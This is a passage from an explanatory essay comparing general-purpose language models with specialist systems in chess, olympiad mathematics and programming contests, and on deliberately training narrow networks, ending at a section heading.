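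GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct has some bearing on the transfer claim because it is a general-purpose language model that plays chess far better than its other abilities would predict, and its developers may not have been trying to produce this. But it still plays like an amateur, and it kept its other abilities. A chess engine plays far better than an amateur and can do nothing else.

### Reasoning before moving

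Training data alone cannot explain how well a model plays, because the same network plays much better when it writes out its reasoning first. The leaderboard lists several models both with and without this reasoning.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 220 | 1085 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 175 | 1010 |
| GPT-5.2 | 645 | 1072 |
| GPT-5.5 | 103 | 523 |

Within each row the network and its training data are the same, so the gains of 420 to 865 points come from letting the model reason. But more reasoning does not always help. GPT-5.5's rating is about the same at its highest setting (501) as at its lowest (523).

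The comparison shows that reasoning helps a model make better use of its chess knowledge. It does not show that the reasoning skill is general, because developers may have used chess problems when they trained models to reason. *LLM CHESS* (2025), which tested more than 50 models, found that the best reasoning models of the time were less impressive at chess than in other fields. That gap would be surprising if reasoning were completely general.

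Games that a model has never seen can help separate the two explanations. In an informal experiment, *LLMs Suck at Deep Thinking Part 3*, GPT-5 scored 4 at chess, 4 at a chess variant and 5 at Shove, a game invented for the purpose. Human players scored 5, 4.5 and 4, and GPT-4o scored 2, 2 and 1. GPT-5's lead over GPT-4o was largest at Shove, for which no training data existed. This favours the reasoning explanation, but the experiment used only a handful of games and coarse scoring. Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) applies a similar idea more carefully. It has the same format as the chess puzzles but uses a variant of another well-known game, which Epoch AI keeps secret so that developers cannot prepare for it.

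### Do chess and programming go together?

If chess draws on general reasoning, models that are good at chess puzzles should also be good at other tasks that take many steps. An analysis posted online in 2026 looked for patterns like this in Epoch AI's collection of benchmark scores. It began with 577 models and 50 tests, and kept the 27 tests with enough models in common.

The analyst first converted each score to a z-score, this time relative to all the models that had taken the test rather than to people. The distance between two tests was the average size of the gap between each model's z-scores on them. Suppose three models have z-scores of 1.2, 0.1 and −0.9 on chess and 1.0, 0.3 and −1.1 on programming. Each gap is 0.2, so the distance is 0.2 and the tests count as close. The analyst then used three standard methods to sort the tests into four groups.

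All three methods grouped chess puzzles with the same five tests. Two involve repairing software and building websites, one involves working from a command line, and two involve paid office work. The analyst suggested that the puzzles and all five tests depend on reasoning through several steps.

The evidence for this is weak. Many pairs of tests had only a few models in common, so one unusual model could considerably change the distance between a pair. The three methods disagreed about many of the other tests, and some groups made little sense. For example, a test of guessing where a photograph was taken was grouped with mathematics and science questions. The analyst had little confidence that the groups would last.

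The z-scores are also hard to compare across tests because each test's average comes from a different set of models. If one test covers models of every age and another covers only the newest, a strong new model could be 1.5 standard deviations above average on the first and average on the second. The distance between the tests would then be large even if they measured the same ability. Tests released at about the same time tend to cover the same models, so the method may partly group tests by release date.

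Even a reliable grouping would have more than one explanation. The general capability factor makes scores on most tests rise and fall together, and a company that invests heavily in programming may also train its models on games. The gains that a single model makes when it reasons are better evidence than the grouping. The results suggest that a language model needs both chess knowledge from its data and the ability to reason with it, but developers disclose too little about their data for anyone to tell how much each contributes.

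### Queen, a language model joined to Leela

Researchers can also put a chess specialist inside a language model. In October 2026, Bhaskar and colleagues at Princeton released Queen, which plays at about the level of a typical grandmaster and explains its moves in ordinary English. It combines a 240-million-parameter network from Leela Chess Zero with SmolLM3-3B, a 3-billion-parameter general-purpose language model that had little or no training on chess.

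Sixteen additional blocks, with about 470 million parameters in total, connect the two. Each block lets the language model draw on Leela's internal activity for the 64 squares while it writes. If h is the language model's activity at some point in its text and e is Leela's activity, a block computes

h′ = h + tanh(α) × A(h, e)

where A picks out the parts of Leela's activity that are relevant to the text and α is an adjustable value that starts at zero. Since tanh(0) is 0, the blocks have no effect at first, and the language model works just as it did before. Training then gradually lets Leela's information in.

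The first stage of training taught the language model to read that information. A program generated four kinds of questions and answers, and the researchers trained the system on them in order of difficulty. They left Leela and the language model unchanged and adjusted only the connecting blocks and some new tokens for squares and pieces.

| What the question is about | Example | Accuracy afterwards |
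|---|---|---|
| The board now | Which pieces are on the g-file? | 99.97% |
| Possible moves now | Which pieces can give check? | 98.97% |
| The board after some given moves | Which pieces are on the fourth rank after the bishop moves to h4? | 99.97% |
| Possible moves after some given moves | Which pieces attack d5 after the pawn moves to e4? | 96.07% |

Next, the model had to learn what an explanation looks like. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote explanations of 15,000 positions for about $650. The researchers discarded those that recommended illegal or bad moves and trained the model on most of the remaining 8,602. After this training, its rating was 1782.

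Queen then went through seven rounds of self-improvement. In each round, it suggested three promising moves for each of hundreds of thousands of positions and explained the position that each move led to. A second language model merged the three explanations into one explanation of the original position. If the merged version predicted better play than Queen's first attempt, according to Stockfish, the researchers kept it and trained Queen to produce it directly. The cycle resembles AlphaZero's, except that Stockfish checked Queen's moves throughout and supplied a good one when all three were bad.

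The rating rose from 1782 to 2697, with one drop along the way, from 2539 to 2434. The median grandmaster is rated 2730 in fast games on Lichess. Among the leading language models, Gemini 3.1 Pro was rated 2201, GPT-5.6 Sol 2071 and GPT-5.6 Luna 1822.

These figures come from only 32 games per model, all against engines. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) notes that two of the eight opponents were Leela networks and that the researchers used Leela's known strength to set the scale. The independent leaderboard gives Gemini 3.1 Pro almost the same rating, 2178, but rates GPT-5.6 Sol nearly 500 points lower, at 1587. Queen would still lead both models if the ratings were off by this much.

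Queen's skill depends on Leela. Bhaskar and colleagues trained a version without the Leela network, giving the language model a written list of the pieces instead, and it lost all 32 games. They report its rating as 514, but a player who loses every game has no measurable rating, and another model that lost all 32 received the same number. They ran this test before the seven rounds of improvement, so the right comparison is with Queen's rating at that stage, 1782. Novaknown instead subtracts 514 from Queen's later rating of 2697 and concludes that removing the engine lowered the rating by 2,183 points.

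In a second test, the researchers kept Leela but skipped the questions about the board, and the model again lost every game. On tactical puzzles, its first move avoided a serious mistake 1.3 per cent of the time, compared with 9.7 per cent without Leela and 73.9 per cent with both Leela and the questions. Leela plays at close to superhuman level, but the language model could not use it until trained to interpret it.

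Leela alone still plays better than Queen, with a rating of 2987 according to Novaknown, so some of the skill is lost when it is put into words. In 1,000 positions with at least five moves of nearly equal value, Queen chose a different move from Leela 54 per cent of the time. This is limited evidence of independent judgement, because small errors could easily change the choice between moves that are almost equally good.

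Queen is also better at playing chess than at explaining it. GPT-5.6 Sol graded explanations from 1 to 5 on how well they used chess ideas, giving 2.76 to Queen's, 3.30 to Gemini 3.1 Pro's and 3.61 to its own. These grades may be biased towards GPT-5.6 Sol's own style. But Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge that Queen sometimes describes ideas that are not present in the position, and that training it on its own explanations can spread such errors.

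Queen shows that developers can make a general-purpose language model far better at a skill by attaching a specialist network. This gives only limited support to the transfer claim, because most of the skill came from a separate network trained only on chess. The researchers tested Queen's play and its explanations of chess, so their results don't show how well SmolLM3 kept its other abilities.

### Training a language model on chess directly

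Progress has been slower without an attached engine. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025), Hwang, Lee and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach chess to three language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models reasoned about puzzle positions and then chose a move. In one version, they earned a reward only for the best move. In another, DeepMind's chess transformer scored every move by its chance of winning, so a decent second choice earned partial credit.

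Partial credit generally worked better, and two of the models learned almost nothing without it. But every model stopped improving once it could solve 25 to 30 per cent of puzzles, below the 60 to 80 per cent that Hwang and colleagues consider expert. The models' teacher solves 95 per cent. First training two of the models on 1,000 examples of o3's reasoning made their reasoning more thorough but didn't raise the limit.

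Hwang and colleagues blame the models' lack of chess knowledge from pretraining. When they gave the original models a position and up to five moves and asked for the resulting position, none of them got any right. Reinforcement learning strengthens what a model already does correctly some of the time, so it can't help much if the model can't follow the game. The models' small size and short training may also have contributed.

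Later work fits this diagnosis. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on chess examples and then with reinforcement learning. The resulting model outperformed the leading open-source reasoning models at chess. When the training examples contained only the best move, the model's written reasoning often didn't match the move it chose. When they contained several moves in sequence, the model played about as well and its reasoning matched its moves.

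Liu and colleagues also tested what chess training does to other abilities. They started with Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model that played worse than random even when given a list of legal moves. They trained it on discussions of chess, then on selected games and reasoning from their own tournament, and finally by reinforcement learning with Stockfish as the judge. Its rating on their scale rose from 1335 to 1776, compared with 1524 for random play and 2220 for Maia-1100. Without a list of legal moves, the share of its moves that were legal rose from 10 to 88 per cent.

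| Test | Before chess training | After |
|---|---|---|
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 25.9 | 48.0 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 18.6 | 19.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 25.2 | 25.2 |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 41.3 | 39.8 |
| CruxEval (predicting what code does) | 73.3 | 72.3 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 85.2 | 83.6 |

Most scores hardly changed, but the score for logic puzzles nearly doubled. After the training, the model worked through these puzzles more systematically and checked its answers. The improvement may come less from chess than from the examples of reasoning, which came from games between language models, so Qwen was also learning to imitate how other models reason. Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen on mathematics by reinforcement learning. Its logic score reached 42.4 with prior training on the chess examples and 28.0 without it.

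Heavier training could do more damage. Hwang and colleagues warn that ChessLLM, which another team trained on 20 billion tokens of chess games, may lose the ability to answer in normal sentences and produce fragments of notation instead. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, though, training on one skill left the model's other abilities largely intact and improved one of them. As in the protein experiments, the model improved at its new subject without becoming a specialist system.

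### Writing the specialist instead

A language model doesn't need to play chess well if it can use a program that does. Tang paired RedPajama, a general-purpose model with 3 billion parameters, with the chess engine Stockfish. RedPajama proposed a move, and Stockfish rejected it if it was illegal or failed to improve the position. Given up to ten attempts with this feedback, RedPajama found a good move in 21.2 per cent of the puzzle positions, compared with 2.0 per cent for ten attempts without feedback. Stockfish solves almost all of these puzzles on its own, so a user who only wanted good moves would use Stockfish directly.

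Models can also write the specialist program themselves. In LLM Skirmish, they write JavaScript programs that play a war game against one another. Claude Opus 4.5 won 85 of its 100 games.

*StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026) set a harder version of this task using StarCraft: Brood War, a game in which players gather resources, build bases and command armies in real time. Each language model had one hour to write a program, or bot, in C++. It could compile its code, play practice games against existing bots and read summaries of those games. The test used whatever code the model had written by the end of the hour.

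Ten language models wrote five bots each. The 50 bots then entered a tournament with nine competitive bots that people had written and three simple demonstration bots. Every bot played every other six times, for a total of 11,346 games. McPheeters used the results to calculate each model's average Elo rating, R, and converted it to a score:

score = 100 × (G(R) − G(weakest)) / (G(strongest) − G(weakest))

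G is the expected share of games that a bot with a given rating would win against the 12 bots that the language models did not write. Scores rescale G so that the weakest demonstration bot gets 0 and Stardust, the best bot written by people, gets 100. For example, if G is 10 per cent for the weakest demonstration bot and 85 per cent for Stardust, a model whose bots have a G of 40 per cent scores 100 × (40 − 10)/(85 − 10), or 40.

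GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 effectively tied for first place among the language models. GPT-6 Sol was close behind, and the other seven scored clearly lower. The scores also correlated strongly with four programming tests, which is to be expected because writing the bot is a programming task. The exact correlations are unreliable because each comparison included at most ten models.

The finished bot is a specialist system that can only play one side in one type of StarCraft match. The language model takes no part in the games. In Chollet's terms, the bot is the skill program, and the model did the work that IBM's engineers did for Deep Blue. The model itself might be hopeless at controlling an army move by move.

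A language model's ability to write programs makes its capabilities harder to describe. A test of the network alone would show no skill at StarCraft, while a test that allowed an hour of programming would show considerable skill. The ability to program also limits what developers could achieve by removing a skill from a network. A model that could no longer play chess but could still program could write a chess engine, or run Stockfish if it had access to a computer.

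## Mathematics and programming contests, where general models overtook specialists

Chess engines are still far ahead of language models at chess, but specialist systems have lost their lead in some other fields. In 2024, the best AI result at the International Mathematical Olympiad came from two systems DeepMind built for mathematics. A year later, general-purpose language models beat that result, and by the end of 2026 they were settling famous open problems.

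The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets six problems in algebra, geometry, number theory and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging things). Each problem is worth seven points, and contestants write their proofs in two sessions of four and a half hours.

### AlphaGeometry

DeepMind's first system for olympiad problems, AlphaGeometry, handled only geometry. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a loop between two programs. A deduction engine applies the rules of geometry to the known facts until it can derive nothing new. If that doesn't prove the result, a small language model adds a point to the diagram, and the engine runs again.

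Suppose a triangle ABC has equal sides AB and AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The engine gets stuck, so the language model proposes D, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD now have three pairs of equal sides, because AB equals AC, BD equals DC, and they share AD. The engine can deduce that their angles match, which completes the proof. Harder problems may need several added points, and there are infinitely many places to put each one.

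The language model learned from synthetic examples. A program generated nearly a billion random diagrams, and the engine deduced what it could from each. The program then traced each deduced fact back to find which points its proof used. Some proofs used points that were not needed to state the fact. Anyone proving the fact from scratch would have to think of adding those points, so they served as examples of useful constructions. After removing duplicates, Trinh and colleagues had 100 million theorems with proofs, about 9 million of which included such a construction.

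The network has 151 million parameters and a vocabulary of 757 tokens. Like other language models, it predicts the next token, but its language can describe only plane geometry, so it is as specialized as the chess-trained KinGPT. Trinh and colleagues tested several methods on 30 IMO problems.

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 writing whole proofs | 0 |
| Wu's method, the previous best, which uses algebra | 10 |
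| Deduction engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with points suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with points suggested by hand-written rules | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

The engine consists entirely of built-in knowledge and accounts for more than half of AlphaGeometry's score. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) describes HAGeo, a later system with no neural network, which combines a deduction engine with hand-written rules for adding points. According to *AI for Mathematics* (2026), a survey, those rules favour midpoints, reflections and the intersections of lines and circles, and HAGeo also reaches gold-medal level. Olympiad geometry is therefore a lot like chess, in that it has a short list of rules but requires a very large search.

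AlphaGeometry's notation could express only 75 per cent of the IMO's geometry problems. Its successor, AlphaGeometry 2, has a broader notation and a deduction engine about 100 times faster, and was trained on roughly ten times as much synthetic data. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that AlphaGeometry 2 could solve 83 per cent of the IMO geometry problems from the past 25 years, compared with 53 per cent for the original.

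### AlphaProof

For the other subjects, DeepMind built AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean's checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) treats proving a theorem as a game. The position is the list of statements still to prove, and a move is a short Lean command. Each move loses one point, so shorter proofs score higher.

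AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters and, like AlphaZero's, produces two outputs to guide a search. One suggests promising moves and the other estimates how many steps remain. Some moves split a problem into parts, all of which need proofs. If one part needs 3 more steps and another needs 7, AlphaProof values the position at −7, the number of steps in the longer part, instead of −10, the total for both. This encourages it to split problems into parts of similar difficulty.

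AlphaProof's network first learned to predict text from about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then trained on some 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs. The main training was reinforcement learning, which required an enormous supply of problems because each theorem is a new starting point, whereas every chess game starts from the same position. A version of Google's Gemini translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements, often producing many versions of one problem. Faulty translations did little harm. If "every even number" became "every number", the statement might be false, but AlphaProof could still practise by disproving it.

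This stage took about 80,000 processor-days, equivalent to 4,000 of Google's specialised chips running for 20 days. AlphaProof could also train further on a hard problem during the test. It generated easier, broader or otherwise related versions of the problem, trained on them, and then tried the original again with the improved network.

AlphaProof's performance varied widely even within mathematics. With this extra training, it solved 75.7 per cent of past IMO problems in number theory and 72.6 per cent in algebra, but only 20.3 per cent in combinatorics.

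At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved both algebra problems and the number theory problem, including one that only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem within 19 seconds of receiving a version written in the system's own notation. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. The four solutions all earned full marks, for a total of 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal.

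AlphaProof worked under much easier conditions than the students. Experts translated the problems by hand, and AlphaProof spent two to three days on each one it solved. Several problems required finding an answer and then proving it. For these, Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, proposed hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. The specialist systems of 2024 already relied on a general model to supply training problems and guess answers.

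### Gold in ordinary language

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a language model had solved five of the six problems at that year's IMO, scoring 35 points, enough for gold. Both models read the official problems and wrote proofs in ordinary language within the students' time limits.

OpenAI's researchers described their system as an experimental reasoning model that worked without tools or internet access. One of them, Noam Brown, said it "isn't an IMO-specific model" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). Three former medallists graded each proof and had to agree on the mark.

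The IMO's coordinators graded Google's entry, a version of Gemini Deep Think, which explores several lines of reasoning at once. Google prepared it more specifically for the contest. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, say that the company trained it further with reinforcement learning on problem-solving and theorem-proving data, and gave it a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and general hints about IMO problems.

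Google's result therefore shows that a general-purpose model with mathematical preparation could beat the previous year's specialists. OpenAI's result is better evidence that contest-specific preparation was unnecessary, although this relies on the company's description of its own training. A model whose training was "not IMO-specific" could still have been trained on a great deal of mathematics.

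### Open problems in 2026

Contest problems have known solutions that use a limited set of ideas. Hubert and colleagues expected research to be harder for AlphaProof because research often requires new concepts. In 2026, the research breakthroughs came from general-purpose models.

In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, for a given number of points. Mathematicians had believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible. The model found an infinite family of arrangements in which the number of pairs grows as a higher power of the number of points than in those grids. OpenAI described it as a general-purpose reasoning model and said it had not been trained specifically for mathematics, given a system for searching through proof strategies, or targeted at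 this problem. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* also called it a language model trained for general reasoning.

Tools played a much larger part in a result that Anthropic published in August. It concerned the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that certain zeros of a function connected with prime numbers all lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6 per cent of them do, and an unreleased research version of Claude raised the figure to 67.2 per cent. An employee who was not a mathematician had asked it to attempt the full hypothesis. Its first 650 ideas failed. On a second attempt, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which wrote hundreds of Python scripts, ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work. They also downloaded 54 papers to make sure the result was new. They worked in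 Claude Code, a general programming tool. The employee's later messages were mostly encouragement, such as "keep going".

In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the full hypothesis with Claude and released the proof in Lean. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its main library checked the 17 million lines within a day and expressed full confidence in the proof. The general-purpose model had both an expert collaborator and a specialist program to check the proof. An AI-written version in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge called it unreadable.

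On 4 December OpenAI released a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that certain four-dimensional shapes must be ordinary spheres even when their smoothness is taken into account. The release contains six papers and a Lean proof of the central counterexample (GeekRadar, *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?*, 2026). Morrison (2026) explains in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* that OpenAI gave two proofs by different routes, only one of which had a Lean version at the time. Morrison had helped develop the theory behind the other.

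Lean can verify that a proof is correct, but not how general the system that found it was. The unit distance result is the clearest case of a general model working without special help, because OpenAI stated how it had trained and used the model. The two results on the Riemann hypothesis show what a general model can do with the help of ordinary programming tools, a proof checker or an expert. None of these three results came from a system like AlphaProof, which outputs only Lean code.

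### OpenAI's programming study

OpenAI compared a general approach with a contest-specific one more directly in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). The study tested three related models. The first, o1, was an early reasoning model. OpenAI made the second, o1-ioi, by giving a copy of o1 more reinforcement learning on hard programming problems. It ran o1-ioi with a procedure that engineers had designed for the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. The third, o3, came later and did not use that procedure.

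An IOI problem consists of subtasks that earn points separately. For each subtask, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs. It also wrote programs to generate 256 test inputs. A selection procedure then grouped solutions that gave the same output on every input, because correct programs must produce the same outputs, whereas incorrect ones often fail in different ways. The procedure ranked the groups using test results and a learned estimate of quality, with weights that the engineers had tuned on earlier contests. It then submitted the best candidates, starting with the hardest subtask, up to the limit of 50 submissions per problem.

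OpenAI first tested the models on problems from Codeforces, a website whose contests give competitors a rating much like Elo.

| System | Codeforces rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, also rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
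| o1-ioi, full procedure | 2214 | 98th |
| o3, early version | 2724 | 99.8th |

The extra training added 134 points to o1's rating, and the procedure added another 407. Most of those 407 points came from the simplest step, throwing away programs that failed the tests printed with the problem.

The 2024 IOI had six problems worth 600 points in total, and a gold medal required about 360. OpenAI entered o1-ioi under the contest's rules and tested o3 on the same problems afterwards.

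| System | Submissions allowed per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi, submissions chosen at random | 50 | 156 |
| o1-ioi, full procedure | 50 | 213 |
| o1-ioi, no selection | 10,000 | 362.14 |
| o3 | 50 | 395.64 |

With 10,000 submissions, o1-ioi narrowly reached gold, so its attempts included enough correct programs, but it had trouble identifying them. Even with help from the hand-designed procedure, it placed only in the 49th percentile.

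During training, o3 learned to do some of this checking itself. When a solution was hard to verify, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, ran both on small inputs and compared the results. OpenAI still needed a rule for choosing submissions, but the rule was very simple. Of the 1,024 attempts it generated per problem, OpenAI submitted the 50 on which o3 had used the most computation.

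### Did generality win?

The o1-ioi system was a general-purpose language model with extra programming training and a contest procedure attached, so it was not a specialist in the way that Stockfish is. The study shows that a stronger general model did not need the procedure. It does not show that general systems beat specialised ones, because it did not test a network trained only on programming.

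OpenAI also changed more than the test-time procedure. It trained o3 with far more computing power than o1, and the version that took the IOI test had learned from newer data. OpenAI did not report a test of o3 with the old procedure, or of an o1 trained with as much computing power as o3. Either might have scored higher than the systems in the tables. Although o3 used no programming-specific procedures at test time, its skill at writing and checking code still came from training.

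Contest-specific engineering also continued to work for weaker models. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025), Samadi, Ficek and colleagues brought gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, to gold level on the 2025 IOI. Their method, much like o1-ioi's, generated many programs, grouped them by behaviour, ranked the groups and submitted programs from each in turn. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) also specialised the model itself, using selected problems, synthetic reasoning examples, reinforcement learning and repeated correction of its answers.

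Better evidence for generality came from OpenAI's entry in the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics. The Decoder reports that it used a group of general-purpose reasoning models without training any of them for the contest. The system kept to the limit of 50 submissions and finished behind only five of 330 human contestants. The best model in the group had just reached gold standard at the mathematics olympiad. In September 2025 an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the main university programming contest, where the best human team solved 11. Willison (2025) quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying that this entry used no custom procedure and no model trained for the event.

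AlphaProof could not have entered a programming contest, and AlphaGeometry could not attempt the IMO's algebra problems. Tuning for either contest does not easily explain why one model excelled at both mathematics and programming, though heavy training on both subjects might. The results matter for the transfer claim because OpenAI and Google reached this level by improving broad models, and the results give no indication that the skill would survive without that breadth.

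### Why proteins are different

Language models have not overtaken AlphaFold in this way, partly because the text of a contest problem contains everything needed to solve it. A protein's sequence can also be written as a string of letters, but ordinary writing contains little from which a network could learn how thousands of such sequences fold.

Knowing many methods also helps in mathematics. Claude's bound on the zeros combined two recent lines of research with a paper from 2000, and the proofs about four-dimensional spheres used tools from different parts of mathematics. A model that has learned from the whole literature has an advantage at this. AlphaFold applies the same calculation to every protein, so knowledge of unrelated subjects would help it little.

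Checking is also easier. Lean can verify a proof, and a computer can run a program against test cases, so reinforcement learning can draw on millions of attempts without laboratory experiments. This advantage is smaller for proofs in ordinary language. Brown noted that experts take hours to grade an IMO proof, and said that OpenAI had developed new training techniques for tasks that are hard to verify.

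Chess helps separate these explanations because specialist engines remain far ahead of general models, even though chess positions are easy to write as text and a computer can check the result of every game. Chess does not require varied methods, because searching and evaluating positions is enough. Olympiad geometry is similar, since a deduction engine can solve most problems, often in seconds, when extra points are added to the diagram. General models therefore probably pulled ahead in the rest of mathematics mainly because it requires more varied methods, although this comparison covers only a few fields.

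### Does the training lift other skills?

Developers now use a lot of reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, which could make a model's abilities lopsided or teach it to reason better about everything. *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (2025) uses the term "math for AI" for the more hopeful idea, that practice at mathematics develops general reasoning.

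Whether gains in mathematics carry over to other tasks seems to depend on how a model is trained. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) took models that had improved at mathematics and compared their performance on other reasoning tasks, such as science questions and planning, and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as conversation. Some models' gains carried over and others' did not. Models trained by reinforcement learning transferred better than those trained to imitate worked solutions, whatever their size, design or data. One plausible reason is that reinforcement learning makes solutions the model already produces more likely, whereas imitation shifts it towards someone else's way of writing.

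OpenAI's programming study also tested transfer between more similar skills, from contest problems to practical software work. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real faults in software projects, o1-preview scored 8.1 percentage points above GPT-4o, o1 gained a further 8.6 and o3 another 22.8. On 65 larger projects from the recruitment company HackerRank, o1-preview's success rate on the first attempt was about 10 points higher than GPT-4o's, and o1 gained another 3 to reach 63.9 per cent. These gains are large, but both tests are still programming and OpenAI may have trained the models on similar work, so the results cannot show how much of the improvement came from the contest problems.

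Smaller experiments, which control the training better, have found smaller effects. In the chess study by Liu and colleagues, reinforcement learning on mathematics did little to improve Qwen's logic unless the model had first been trained on examples of reasoning. The experiment with protein questions produced only a modest gain on other tests. Both used models far smaller than the ones that won olympiad gold, and larger models trained for longer might transfer skills either more or less.

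The leading models are also somewhat uneven across skills. Claude's relative strength in software engineering suggests that developers can favour programming over mathematics, though the gap can be small. GPT-5.5 came out nine months after OpenAI's olympiad gold, yet on one chess leaderboard it plays little better than a program that picks legal moves at random. However, its chess rating varies widely between tests.

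## An experiment on training narrow networks and cutting down broad ones

The makers of the systems described so far wanted a strong chess player, an accurate forecast or a gold medal, and how broad each system turned out to be was a by-product. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) studied how to make a system narrow on purpose. They noted that the best models at mathematics and programming can also answer questions about Roman history and home cooking. A narrower model could be smaller and cheaper to run, and it might be safer because it would have fewer dangerous abilities. They asked when developers can train a strong narrow network from scratch, and whether developers can instead cut one out of a broad network.

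### Short parities and long ones

The parity of a set of bits (ones and zeros) is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. In the sparse parity task, a network receives a long string of bits and has to output the parity of just a few of them. It has to learn which bits matter from examples that include the right answers.

Parity is hard to learn because changing any one of the relevant bits flips the answer, so a network that has found three of four relevant positions can still only guess. In a string of 64 bits, there are 635,376 ways to choose four positions and about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. The difficulty of learning a parity grows exponentially with the number of relevant positions, although networks do not try the combinations one by one.

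Michaud and colleagues designed a version in which short parities combine into a long one. Control bits at the start of the string select which groups of positions count toward the parity, and no two groups overlap. For example, a string might have three control bits followed by the nine task bits 1 0 1 1 1 0 1 0 1.

| Control bits | Positions that count | Values there | Number of ones | Answer |
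|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 0 0 | 1, 4, 8 | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 1 0 | 2, 5, 6 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 0 1 | 3, 7, 9 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 1 1 | All nine | All nine bits | 6 | 0 |

The three short parities are 0, 1 and 1, and their parity is 0, the same as the parity of all nine bits. A network that can already compute the short parities therefore only has to combine three values to get the parity of all nine.

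### Broad data for a narrow task

The main experiment used 64 task bits and four groups of four, so the combined task was the parity of 16 bits. The networks were small, with two hidden layers (the layers between input and output) of 128 neurons each. A neuron adds up its inputs, weighted by the network's parameters, and passes on a result.

Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks, each starting from different random parameters, on equal amounts of the four simple tasks and the combined task. Within two billion samples, 27 of the 40 learned the combined task, usually in the first 200 million. When they trained on the combined task alone, none of 40 networks learned it within two billion samples. Only a fifth of the mixed data came from the combined task, so the networks trained on it alone were trained on at least as many examples of it as the networks that learned it.

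The simple tasks probably help with the combined task because they train the first hidden layer to compute the parity of each group. The second layer can then compute the parity of those four results. The network never has to learn a 16-bit parity directly, so the combined task becomes about as hard as a four-bit one. When the network trains on the combined task alone, computing one group's parity doesn't improve its answers until it also computes the other three, so nothing in training favors learning the first one.

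Networks with a single hidden layer have no second layer in which to combine the results. When Michaud and colleagues trained 40 of these on the mixed data, 19 learned the combined task, and they took much longer. With the layer widened to match the larger network's parameter count, only 16 of 40 succeeded. Both results are still much better than none of 40, so broad data must also help in some way that does not depend on one layer building on another. The experiment did not establish how.

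A later paper gives a formula for this kind of trade-off. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, estimate the time a network takes to acquire a skill as

T ∝ κ / p

where p is the share of training examples that require the skill and κ is how hard the skill is to learn, given what the network already knows. Suppose the combined task has a difficulty of 1,000 for an untrained network but only 10 for one that knows the simple skills, and each simple skill has a difficulty of 8. Training on the combined task alone takes 1,000/1, or 1,000 units of time. In a mixture of five equal parts, each simple skill applies to its own fifth of the examples and to the combined fifth, so the network learns all four in 8/0.4, or 20 units. The combined task then takes 10/0.2, or 50 units, for a total of 70. The broad route is much faster even though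 most of the data concern other tasks.

The mix of tasks in the training data also matters. Minniti and colleagues trained networks on a related task that included simple parities and combinations built on them. When combinations were only slightly more common than simple parities, the networks learned the simple parities first. When combinations were five times as common, the networks learned most of them directly. Training on broad data therefore does not guarantee that a network will build complex skills out of simple ones, at least when it can also learn the complex skills directly.

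### Does this happen outside parity?

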